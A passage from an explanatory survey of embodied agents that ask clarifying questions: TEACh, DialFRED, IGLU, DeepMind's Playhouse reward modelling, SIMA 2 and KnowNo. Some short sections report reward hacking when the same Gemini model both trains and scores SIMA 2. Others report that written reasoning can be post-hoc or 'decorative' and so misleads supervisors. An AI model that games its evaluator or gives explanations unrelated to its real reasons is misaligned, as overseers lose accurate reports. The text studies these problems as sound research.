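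| Acknowledge | "perfect" | 7,421 |
| Give an object's location or other details | "knife is behind the sink" | 6,946 |
| Ask for an instruction | "what should I do today?" | 4,043 |
| Ask for an object's location or other details | "where is the mug?" | 2,010 |
| Ask for confirmation | "Should I clean the cup?" | 726 |
| Offer alternatives | "yellow or blue mug?" | 123 |
| Give negative feedback | "that is not correct" | 46 |

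Someone who asks "Where is the mug?" already understands the request and needs help carrying it out, so this isn't a clarification question in the stricter sense. The two dialogue acts closest to clarification, asking for confirmation and offering alternatives, make up only about 2% of the labels. TEACh is therefore a better source of examples for finding things than for resolving ambiguity. Negative feedback is even rarer, probably because people correct each other by giving a new instruction, such as "Empty first."

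Location questions are common partly because TEACh's Commanders can look up the answer. Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?*, had 22 people play a robot that sorted tools with made-up names on a spacecraft. The Commander in that study didn't know where the tools were. In the version where the Commander led the conversation, people who asked a larger share of location questions tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.72, from only about ten people). A robot that learned from TEACh to ask where everything is would annoy users who don't know either.

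Gella and colleagues then added the labels to the network's text input for EDH. Success in familiar rooms rose from 10.5% to 12.2%, which their summary reports as "up to 2 points". In new rooms it hardly changed, from 7.5% to between 7.4% and 7.7%, depending on where they put the labels. A robot wouldn't have these human labels, but it could predict them fairly well. A separate network labelled messages correctly about 86% to 88% of the time when it had the earlier messages and their labels.

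Predicting the type of the next message was much harder. Even with human labels for the earlier messages and information about who would speak next, the network was right only about 55% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that people give information before anyone asks for it. For example, a Commander who has just asked for a sliced tomato may also say where the knife is.

### An agent that chooses its questions

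In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) let the agent ask its own questions. They split and recombined the steps in ALFRED's chores into 25 kinds of short task and often shortened the instructions, for example by telling the agent to "open the microwave" without giving directions to it. The agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. A script with access to the simulator's data answers with sentences such as "You should turn right."

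A questioner network decides whether to ask a question and which one to ask, and a performer network acts on the instruction and any answers. The questioner first learned to copy human choices from a collection of 53,000 questions and answers. Two people who saw the same task agreed on which question to ask only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Gao and colleagues then trained the questioner by trial and error. It earned 1 point for a finished task, and lost 0.01 for each step, 0.05 for each question and 0.1 for a question that the answerer couldn't handle. A question that doesn't change the number of steps is worth asking if it raises the probability of success by more than 5 percentage points. This is the earlier rule for when to ask, with L = 1 and c = 0.05, but the questioner has to learn from experience how much an answer helps.

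| How the agent gets answers | Success in new rooms | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 18.3% | 0 |
| Random type of question | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Every valid question, at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Learned questions, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Learned questions, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

Asking questions raised the success rate from 18.3% to 33.6%, but random questions already raised it to 27.9%, so not all of the gain is due to asking good questions. The agent that asked nothing also used a different performer, trained without questions and answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data. Testing the other performer without any answers would have separated the effect of the training data from the effect of the answers.

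The evidence that a few questions are enough is stronger. When Gao and colleagues made questions almost free and allowed one after every step, the agent asked 21 per task and succeeded 34.7% of the time, only 1.1 points more than with 0.71 questions. Letting it ask only when its two most likely actions had similar probabilities gave 33.0% with 0.31 questions. (KnowNo, the system that uses conformal prediction, has a more careful way of setting such a threshold.)

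The agent also adapted when the script left half of all questions about locations unanswered. It asked fewer of them and more about which way to turn, and its success rate fell only to 32.2%.

### Builders who notice missing information

DialFRED's agent chooses from a fixed set of questions, but in Minecraft building tasks the missing information could be anywhere in the instruction. Anjali Narayan-Chen and colleagues introduced a two-player version of these tasks in 2019, in which an Architect sees a target structure and types instructions to a Builder, who places the blocks and can ask questions. Their Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 conversations.

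The IGLU (interactive grounded language understanding) contests adopted the same roles. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the data. Full conversations were slow to collect. The 47 completed games took a median of 59 minutes and produced 126 clarification questions, so the researchers simplified the task. One worker built something for a minute and wrote instructions for it. Another worker either followed the instructions or marked them as unclear and asked a question.

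Workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. Many of these omitted a colour, a number or a direction. Others were unclear only because of what was already in the world. One worker, told to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks", found four and asked which three. SHRDLU could have detected that problem by counting the blocks, but some gaps are harder to define.

The contests divided the problem into when to ask and what to ask. For the first part, a program has to predict which instructions a worker marked as unclear. It is scored by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls if the program misses unclear instructions or flags clear ones. A language model scored 0.732 when it read only the instruction and 0.761 when it also read a description of the blocks already in place. The small difference suggests that the model relied mostly on the wording, although the question about the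 four red blocks depended on the scene.

For the second part, the program ranks a pool of questions that people had asked instead of writing its own. It scores 1 for ranking the right question first, 0.5 for ranking it second, and so on. The better of two trained systems averaged 0.596, compared with 0.341 for a standard keyword search.

Mohanty and colleagues report no comparison of building with and without questions. Their simplified task ended when the second worker asked a question, so we can't tell from these scores whether an answer would have helped the worker finish the structure.

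### A recording can't answer a new question

The same objection applies to most results on TEACh. In EDH and TfD, the program reads the questions a human Follower asked and the replies, but it can't ask its own. Suppose it finds two mugs where the human, who was facing the other way, saw only one. It should ask which one to use, but the recording contains no answer, so it has to guess. These tests measure how well a program understands a recorded conversation, and a program that can't take part in one could still score well.

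Later messages also depend on what the human Follower had done. The message "Empty first" makes no sense if the program hasn't filled the mug. The recorded CerealBar games have the same problem. DeepMind reduces it for its game agents by replaying a session up to a certain point, then letting the agent take over.

The most direct solution is to use live people. Amazon's SimBot contest for university teams started with TEACh's recordings and then used conversations with Alexa customers, who spoke to a robot in a simulated building and rated it afterwards. Those customers could answer any question the robot asked, and could lose patience if it asked too many. But no two customers would say the same things, so a fair comparison between robots takes many conversations. A rating also combines how well the robot understood, how quickly it moved and whether the customer enjoyed the game.

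Simulated users are cheaper than human ones and make tests easier to repeat. DialFRED uses a simple scripted answerer, which Gao and colleagues themselves call crude. A language model could play the Commander in TEACh more flexibly. Given the remaining steps and the locations of objects, it could answer whatever the Follower asked in ordinary English. The household agent that guessed which snacks a user wanted had a simulated user of this kind.

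Such a simulated user may be unrealistically good. It would probably answer promptly and accurately unless told not to, whereas TEACh's human Commanders sent people to the wrong places and changed their minds about tissue boxes. Withholding some answers, as Gao and colleagues did, tests how an agent handles one kind of bad user. Mistaken answers would be a harder test, since the agent would have to notice that the Commander was wrong. Before relying on scores from a simulated user, researchers should also check that those scores rank robots in the same order as scores from real people.

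Newer language models are much better at turning a typed command into a plan. For *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers gave commands to a robot in TEACh's version of the simulator, which paused after every action so that they could interrupt. The researchers then gave 484 of these commands to two models, along with a text description of the situation and five similar examples. Without extra training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced exactly the right plan for 67% of the commands, and the open model Qwen3 for 59%.

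These figures aren't comparable with the Episodic Transformer's 5%. The models received the names of nearby objects as text, so they didn't have to recognise them, and the researchers scored the plans without requiring the robot to carry them out. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote about three-quarters of the reference plans and an expert only accepted them, which may have favoured GPT-5-mini.

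Both models had trouble with commands that interrupted a task. During data collection, one user told the robot to move an egg to the counter and then, when the robot was already holding it, typed "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1 planned to pick the egg up again. The scoring marked a plan as wrong if it used a different object from the reference plan, even if that object was just another potato. The model got no credit for asking which potato the person meant.

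## DeepMind's game agents: from human ratings in the Playhouse to SIMA 2

Like the TEACh researchers, a team at DeepMind began with recordings of one person instructing another, but it then had people judge the agents it trained on those recordings. In the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture, a setter gave a solver instructions and questions for five minutes at a time. Some setters could ask for whatever they liked, while others got a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". Sometimes the prompt came with a restriction, such as avoiding the words "bed", "door" and "window", so the setter had to describe things in other ways.

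An agent trained by behavioural cloning on these sessions was often competent, but its success on a scripted test of putting one object next to another levelled off after about 700,000 training updates. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the team used human judgements to improve the agent further.

### Marking moments in a recording

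People first played the setter while the cloned agent played the solver. In some sessions, a second person watched through the agent's camera, took control when the agent failed, finished the task and handed control back. The recordings of these sessions show the agent's mistakes followed by the person's corrections.

Raters then watched recordings of agents and of human solvers, and marked the moments when the solver made progress or regressed. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck got a positive mark and wandering into another room got a negative one. Raters could scroll back and forth through the recordings. They left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, about 14 per session. Most sessions had only one rater.

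The team used the marks to train a reward model that assigns a utility, U, to everything that has happened in a session up to a given moment. It adapted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores. If someone compares A with B, the model gives the probability that they prefer A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal utilities, the probability is 0.5, and if A's utility is higher by 2, it is 0.88. Normally A and B are separate attempts at a task, but the team's *inter-temporal* version compares two moments in the same session. A positive mark between the two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark counts as a preference for the earlier one.

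Training makes the preferences implied by the marks as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. If u₁ is the utility at the earlier moment and u₂ the utility at the later one, the loss for the pair is:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) |
| None | C · (u₂ − u₁)² |
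| Both kinds | None, because training skips the pair |

The third row keeps the utility steady while nothing noteworthy happens, with a strength set by the constant C. Because the loss depends on whether a mark falls between two moments, a mark that comes a second late still has the right effect on most pairs. The team also tried a network that predicted the marks at each time step, and agents trained with it did significantly worse.

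The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next moment) − U(current moment)

Here is how this might work for the orange duck, with invented utilities:

| What the agent does | Rater's mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | none | 0.0 | none |
| Picks up the duck | positive | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wanders into the pantry | negative | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Enters the bedroom | positive | 1.7 | +0.8 |
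| Puts the duck on the shelf | positive | 3.0 | +1.3 |

The network's output is consistent with the first mark, so the loss for that pair is only 0.20. If the network had output a utility of −1.5 after the agent picked up the duck, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have raised the utility. Marks of both kinds fall between the start and the visit to the pantry, so training never compares those two moments directly.

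The rewards add up to 3.0, the final utility minus the initial one, because the utilities in between cancel out. This makes some kinds of cheating harder. If dropping the duck and picking it up again brings the utility back to where it was, the agent gains nothing overall by repeating this.

The team also created false examples by pairing a recording with an instruction from another session or by replacing the solver's words. Training on these examples made the network's scores depend on whether the behaviour matched the request. The finished reward model could score speech as well as movement, and it penalised a wrong but plausible answer less than an incoherent one.

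### Practising with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than live human partners can provide, so the team used a method called setter-replay. Software recreates the house's layout from a recorded session and replays everything the human setter said and did, while the agent acts freely as the solver. The reward model scores the agent's actions. The team kept training the agent to imitate human solvers at the same time.

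The recorded setter can't respond to the agent. In one example from the raters' guide, a setter says to put the ball in the box and the solver asks, "The white or the red one?" Raters were to mark this question as positive because it was relevant. An agent that asks it during replay may therefore earn some reward, but it gets no answer. It can't practice using one or learn how much one would have helped. It could learn to use answers only by copying human pairs.

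Later instructions may also not fit what the agent has done, as with the TEACh and CerealBar recordings. For example, the replayed setter may go on to the next instruction while the agent is still looking for the ball.

To keep a policy close to human behaviour, researchers often penalise it for departing from the version trained by imitation. The team found that it needed this penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to produce language, which suggests that learning when to speak was delicate.

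The team trained a second network to imitate setters and give the instructions, as a possible alternative to replay. Live users rated solvers trained with these artificial setters about as highly as solvers trained with replay. The new solvers did worse on difficult recorded scenarios but matched the others on easier ones. The team considers it hard to train a useful artificial setter, which has to make requests that are coherent, varied and possible in the current room.

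### How well the ratings worked

People played the setter live with the finished agents, giving an average of 3.5 instructions per session, and judged the agent trained on human ratings successful 89% of the time. The paper reports this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished faster than one trained only by imitation. The gains were larger for moving things than for answering questions.

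A harder test used 162 scenarios from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and people judged the results. The agent that had learned from ratings, with 71 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), beat an imitation-only agent with 165 million, so the team could not have achieved the same improvement just by building a larger imitator.

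The agents trained on scripted rewards did poorly on these scenarios. One of their six training tasks always had the form "Put object X next to Y". But the scenarios included a request to put "the light object under the dining furniture", which requires the agent to work out what counts as light and as dining furniture. Agents can't get practice at this from a scripted reward unless somebody writes a check for it in advance.

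The team also tested whether repeating the process would keep improving the agent. It collected 55,000 sessions in which people asked the imitation-trained agent to build a tower, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. It then repeated the process with 66,000 sessions from the new agent. Each round produced a better builder, and the second-round agent scored higher than people did. The extra sessions matter because a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour its raters have seen, and a better agent does new things. However, the two rounds took 121,000 sessions, which is a lot of human time for a single task.

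The team worried that ratings could make agents short-sighted. Raters find it easier to judge what just happened than whether it will help in two minutes, and the method treats every mark as equally important. For example, if the setter asks for a blue book at the bottom of a finished tower, the agent has to take the tower apart first, but it may hesitate if raters have often marked that kind of thing as a mistake. The team also discounted future rewards by 4% per step in training, which could add to the problem because a reward 17 steps away counted only half as much as an immediate one.

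### SIMA 2: a language model at the keyboard

The Playhouse has a fixed set of rooms and objects. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in commercial video games. It sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. SIMA learned more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, but it couldn't reply to the player.

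*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's large language model. SIMA 2 receives images from the game and the player's instructions, and produces text in a fixed format. Software converts some of that text into key presses and mouse movements. The rest is either a message to the player or internal reasoning, which SIMA 2 can use to choose its next actions. In the game No Man's Sky, a player asked SIMA 2 to look at some egg-shaped objects and find out what they were made of. It confirmed the request, walked over to one, read the text on the screen and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

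Gemini did poorly at this without training in games. On automatically scored tasks, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on succeeded only 3.2% of the time, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after the team had worked on the models' prompts.

Most of the training data came from people. Some played alone and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a setter watching the game and telling a solver what to do. The SIMA Team prefers the paired data in one respect, because the instruction comes before the action and leads to it. A lone player who happens to find iron in a cave might later label the recording "find iron", although they hadn't been looking for it.

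Recordings of play contain no reasoning and little conversation, so the team created "bridge data". It chose a fairly small number of good recordings, each with one instruction and the actions that completed it. Gemini Pro then wrote reasoning and dialogue to match the screen and the player's actions. Training on these recordings with the added text taught SIMA 2 to think and talk in text while playing.

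The next stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Each task has a saved point in a game, an instruction and a test for success. Human contractors suggested many of the tasks after being placed at random points in the games. In the research environments, the software can read the state of the world directly, and in commercial games it often checks for a message on the screen. SIMA 2 also received rewards for correctly answering questions about screenshots.

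These rewards resemble the scripted ones that produced poor results in the Playhouse, but SIMA 2 improved about as much on tasks judged by people as on tasks scored by software. The team doesn't explain why the results differed from those in the Playhouse, but two reasons seem likely. People suggested many of SIMA 2's tasks after looking around the game, so the instructions weren't limited to six templates. Gemini could also interpret phrases like "the house colored like a ripe tomato" before it played any games, whereas the Playhouse agents had to learn nearly all their language from the sessions.

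### Scores against SIMA and people

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports average success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for the original SIMA and 71% for people. The original's score is low partly because the team made the tests harder. Some now require the agent to stop once it has finished, and others to complete several instructions in a row.

The gap between SIMA 2 and people was narrow partly because tasks had time limits, some as short as three seconds. The people had experience with the games but had to meet the same limits as the agent, and they lost time to network delays and to slips of attention that don't affect a program. Without the limits they did better, especially in combat, one of SIMA 2's weaker areas.

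The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never trained on, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. In both, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the original SIMA's. In Minecraft it completed at least some attempts at 26 of the 50 kinds of task, compared with two for the original. On a sample of the tasks, people who were new to the games succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. These figures cover only their first attempts, because after two or three tasks they had learned how the game worked and the team no longer counted them as beginners.

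The training reduced SIMA 2's general ability. It scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a test of difficult science questions. The team calls these reductions modest, and they are modest compared with those in earlier robot models that lost the ability to converse altogether.

### When Gemini sets the tasks and gives the marks

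People had supplied most of SIMA 2's recordings and many of its tasks. The SIMA Team then tried to train it without human help in the game ASKA. One Gemini model looked at the game and proposed a task that SIMA 2 could probably manage. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts and tried again.

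This takes over both of the human roles in the Playhouse:

| Training | Who supplies the tasks | What judges the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Playhouse agent | Recorded human setters | A network trained on human marks |
| SIMA 2 in its training games | People, mostly | Software that checks the game |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Gemini | Gemini |

To measure the effect of practice alone, the team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

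However, the same kind of Gemini model gave both the training rewards and these final scores. If it tends to overrate some behaviour, such as walking purposefully towards a campfire without reaching it, SIMA 2 could learn that behaviour and score higher. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, which helps, but training can produce behaviour that those recordings didn't include.

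A second experiment is more convincing because its outcome can be checked without relying on Gemini's judgment. Gemini chose the training tasks itself and concentrated on SIMA 2's weaknesses, such as ASKA's unusual crafting menu. A person then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game. Within an hour, it had built a shelter and got much further than SIMA 2 could before this training.

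The team also had SIMA 2 practise in photorealistic towns created by Genie 3, a model that generates worlds a user can move through. Scores, again given by Gemini, rose by 25 points or more on many of the practice tasks. They also rose on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural landscapes where SIMA 2 hadn't practised.

The agent can't learn from any of this what a particular player wants. SIMA 2 can learn to build a shelter from a task setter that proposes achievable tasks, but only the player can tell it that the shelter should go by the river, and the agent has to be able to hold a conversation to find that out.

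### Conversation without a score

The SIMA Team claims that SIMA 2 can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The success rates above don't measure this ability, because each test gives the agent an instruction with a fixed definition of success and limited time to carry it out. An agent that paused to ask what the player meant would gain nothing and might run out of time.

The evidence that SIMA 2 can hold a conversation consists of examples, some of them impressive. In one, a player thinks of an object in the virtual world, and SIMA 2 walks around asking questions until it works out what the object is. This shows that it can choose useful questions and act on the replies. But the game requires it to ask questions, so the example doesn't test whether SIMA 2 can notice when an ordinary request is missing information, which is the hard part.

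The training doesn't obviously teach SIMA 2 to ask for clarification. The team's list of what its bridge data covers includes correcting errors, remembering things and following a series of instructions, but not clarification. Each recording already showed someone succeeding at a single instruction, so a question added afterwards would not have reflected real uncertainty. SIMA 2 may have picked up the habit from Gemini, but it would then probably share the weaknesses of chat models, which seldom ask clarifying questions.

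A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could give SIMA 2 the same instruction in two situations that differ in one respect, such as "go to the red house" with one red house in sight and with two. They could count how often it asks a question in each case and how often it reaches the right house after an answer. The DialFRED tests already measured both success and the number of questions.

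SIMA 2 also needed help from the slower Gemini Pro in the guessing game. SIMA 2 uses a small, fast model that has memory of only a short stretch of the game, so the team had Gemini Pro process the recent video, keep a written summary and send SIMA 2 instructions. Together, the two models could also follow a standing instruction. When a player typed "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you" and then told SIMA 2 to go right, it went left. SIMA 2 alone generally follows the latest instruction and makes less use of earlier ones.

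### Reasons written after the fact

Google DeepMind claims in its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), that the agent can describe what it intends to do and the steps it is taking. A player could use such descriptions to supervise the agent, but only if they are reliable.

The bridge data gives some cause for doubt. Suppose a human player turned left out of habit, and a red house happened to be there. Gemini Pro, asked to write reasoning that fits the recording, might write that the player turned left to reach the house. SIMA 2 then learns to produce such explanations along with such movements. The explanation is plausible, but it describes another person's action, and Gemini Pro had no access to that person's reasons. SHRDLU, by contrast, answered "why?" from the goals that had actually driven its arm.

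SIMA 2 can write its reasoning before it acts and take that text into account. When the player mentioned a house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. The text may have guided that choice, or SIMA 2 may have been going there anyway. Researchers could test this by changing "red" to "blue" in the reasoning and seeing where the agent goes. The SIMA Team reports no such experiment, but other researchers have tried similar ones on other agents, with mixed results.

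*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot policy called DeepThinkVLA in simulation. When the instruction named the wrong object, the policy failed much more often. Replacing its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, even though the wrong instruction stayed in place. Wrong reasoning could also make the robot fail, so the reasoning text clearly influenced the movement in this case.

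Driving models gave a different result. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), removing the written reasoning changed the planned route only slightly. Even turning the text into nonsense had only a moderate effect, and for one model that effect may have come from the method used to produce the nonsense, which also made its driving less steady. The link between reasoning and route varied between models. Where it was weak, a passenger who read the reasoning would learn little about where the car was about to go.

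How the model learned to reason may explain part of the difference. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the robot policy, warns that training on annotated reasoning can't by itself guarantee that the text influences the actions, however good the annotations are. It calls reasoning without this influence "decorative". The warning is relevant to SIMA 2's bridge data, though SIMA 2 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between its reasoning and its actions.

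Even when the reasoning text influences an agent's action, it may not explain that action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed agents through their reasoning in a simple grid world. Editing the text strongly shifted which actions they preferred, but without edits, their preferences usually settled well before the reasoning ended. The later sentences could therefore be a justification for a choice the agent had already made.

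Making actions depend heavily on text also has a drawback. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible but wrong arguments into the reasoning of an agent choosing between two actions in a household text game. The original model followed the wrong argument 81.75% of the time, but only 28.25% after it was trained to judge which action was better. The trained model still made some use of its own reasoning, since removing that reasoning lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%. A robot that followed its reasoning as closely as the original model did would be easier to steer by editing that reasoning, but it could also mislead itself more easily. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning can make the stronger vision-language-action models perform worse, because an action then depends on the text as well as on what the robot sees.

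In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train for honest reasoning. They built a second network that scores whether each step of the reasoning matches what the robot sees and follows from the step before, and used the scores as rewards. On an artificial test set, the resulting policy responded to rare situations 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative. The scoring network checks whether the reasoning is well grounded and coherent, but a made-up reason can also be coherent, and it is harder to check whether the reasoning actually caused the action.

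A player supervising a game agent often needs only an accurate prediction of what it will do next. If SIMA 2 announces that it is going to the red house, the player can object before it gets there, without knowing why it chose that house. Anyone can check the announcement against what the agent then does, though the two may not match even when the plan is sensible. *Do What You Say* (2025) names the gap between a robot's written plan and what its movements achieve, and proposes checking for it while the robot is running.

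The true reason matters more when the player wants to keep the agent from repeating a mistake. Suppose SIMA 2 knocks down a fence and explains that it needed wood, so the player tells it where to find more. If it actually mistook the fence for a tree, it will knock down the next fence too.

### After SIMA 2

DeepMind's game research has since moved towards longer tasks. In October 2026, Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reported that four agents running on the Gemini 4 Argon model had defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final opponent, after about 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents divided up the work and warned each other of danger, and all 229 messages they sent were to one another.

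These agents play differently from SIMA 2, so they don't replace it. According to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026), they never saw the screen or used a keyboard. They wrote short programs to control their characters and read the results as text, with the game on its easy setting. The researchers gave them one instruction, to beat the dragon. That goal was clear enough for the agents to work for more than a day without asking what the person wanted. A vaguer request, such as building a nice house, would have been harder to leave with them for 27 hours.

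Another DeepMind project gives the user a larger role. The French article *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4* describes a new version of the world generator in which a Gemini model acts as an agent. The model divides a goal into steps, checks that its actions have worked and changes its plan when the user intervenes. The article gives no measurements of how well it handles interruptions.

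As of August 2026, DeepMind still presented SIMA 2 as its general game agent. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) announced research in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one world for more than 20 years. They want agents that keep learning, plan over weeks or months, and remember far more than current models can hold at once. An agent with such a memory could still follow a standing order long after the player gave it. The work begins in an offline copy of the game, without live players.

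## KnowNo: deciding when a robot should ask for help

The published tests of SIMA 2 scored it on following instructions but not on noticing when an instruction was incomplete. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this second ability. Its system, KnowNo, decides whether a robot should carry out a request or first ask the person what they meant.

In one KnowNo example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Choosing the metal one could start a fire. To apply the rule for weighing a question against a mistake, the robot needs the probability that its best guess is right, but a language model's own estimate of that probability can be badly wrong. KnowNo therefore checks the model's estimates against several hundred requests with known answers.

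### A plan as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives a language model a text description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four different possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which one is right and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next word.

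The letters matter because a model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a long sentence gets a low probability even if it describes a sensible plan. Comparing letters avoids this problem because they are all the same length.

For the bowl, the model might produce these (invented) probabilities:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 |
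| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.09 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 |

The robot now needs a cut-off below which it can ignore an option. If a programmer just picked a number that looked reasonable, nobody would know how often the robot would be wrong.

### Conformal prediction with ten examples

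Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the cut-off so that the right answer stays on the list at least as often as the user demands. It starts from calibration examples, which are past situations where someone has recorded the right option. Each example gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

If the model gave the right option a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05. A high score means the model gave the right option a very low probability.

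Suppose there are ten calibration examples, with these scores: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88. The user wants the right option to stay on the list at least 80% of the time. The method adds one to the number of examples, multiplies by the target and rounds up. Here 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which becomes 9, so the limit is the ninth-lowest score, 0.70. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

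In general, with N examples and an allowed failure rate ε:

q = the score in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the lowest

keep option y if its probability is at least 1 − q

Both ways of putting a bowl in the microwave pass the cut-off of 0.30. Because more than one option remains, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 0.90, only that option would have remained and the robot would have acted without asking.

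This works because the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when ranked with the ten old scores, provided the new request comes from the same source as the others. In nine cases out of eleven, or 82%, it is no higher than the old ninth-lowest score, so the right option stays on the list. This holds even though the robot can't calculate the new score, since it doesn't know which option is right.

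The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets high calibration scores, which lower the cut-off, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target of 85%, but it asked for help with 86% of requests, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

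The target also affects how often the robot asks. At 70%, the eighth-lowest score sets the limit, so the cut-off rises to 0.45 and the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking. At 95%, the limit would be the eleventh-lowest of ten scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

Ten examples are also too few because the 82% is an average over all the sets of ten that someone might have collected. About one set in a hundred would give a cut-off that keeps the right option half the time or less. KnowNo uses 400 examples and a more cautious cut-off, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. For a target of 85%, it aims for roughly 89%. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half.

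### How often the robot asked

The first tests used a simulated arm with three bowls and three blocks. Some instructions used an unusual word for an object, some left a number vague ("a few blocks"), and others asked the arm to put a block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, over 200 trials per method in each setting.

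The most useful comparison is with a method that adds up the model's probabilities, from the highest down, until the total reaches the target. Suppose the target is 80% and the model gives one option 0.78 and no other more than 0.15. It takes a second option to reach 0.80, so the robot asks for help. With the cut-off of 0.30 from the example above, KnowNo would act without asking, because only one option is above the cut-off. In the most ambiguous simulated tasks, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than this method for the same success rate.

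The researchers then tested two physical robots. One sorted three toy foods according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but not donuts, and the model was given only some of those preferences. The other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, handled the two bowls and ambiguous requests, such as one to throw out "it" because it was rotten when an apple and a bottle of water were on the counter. The target success rates were 75% for sorting and 85% in the kitchen. Ren and colleagues adjusted the running-total method to plan as well as KnowNo, so the main difference was how much help each asked for.

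| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, running total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no questions | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen, running total | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking for help clearly improved results, and KnowNo asked for less of it than the alternative did. Still, the sorting robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials and failed in about a quarter of them anyway. Ren and colleagues filled the tests with ambiguous requests, so these rates don't show how often KnowNo would interrupt someone in everyday use.

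### What the guarantee leaves out

A success target of 85% applies to the average over all requests, not to each one. If 80 out of 100 requests are clear and the robot gets them all right, it can meet the target by getting only five of the 20 ambiguous ones right.

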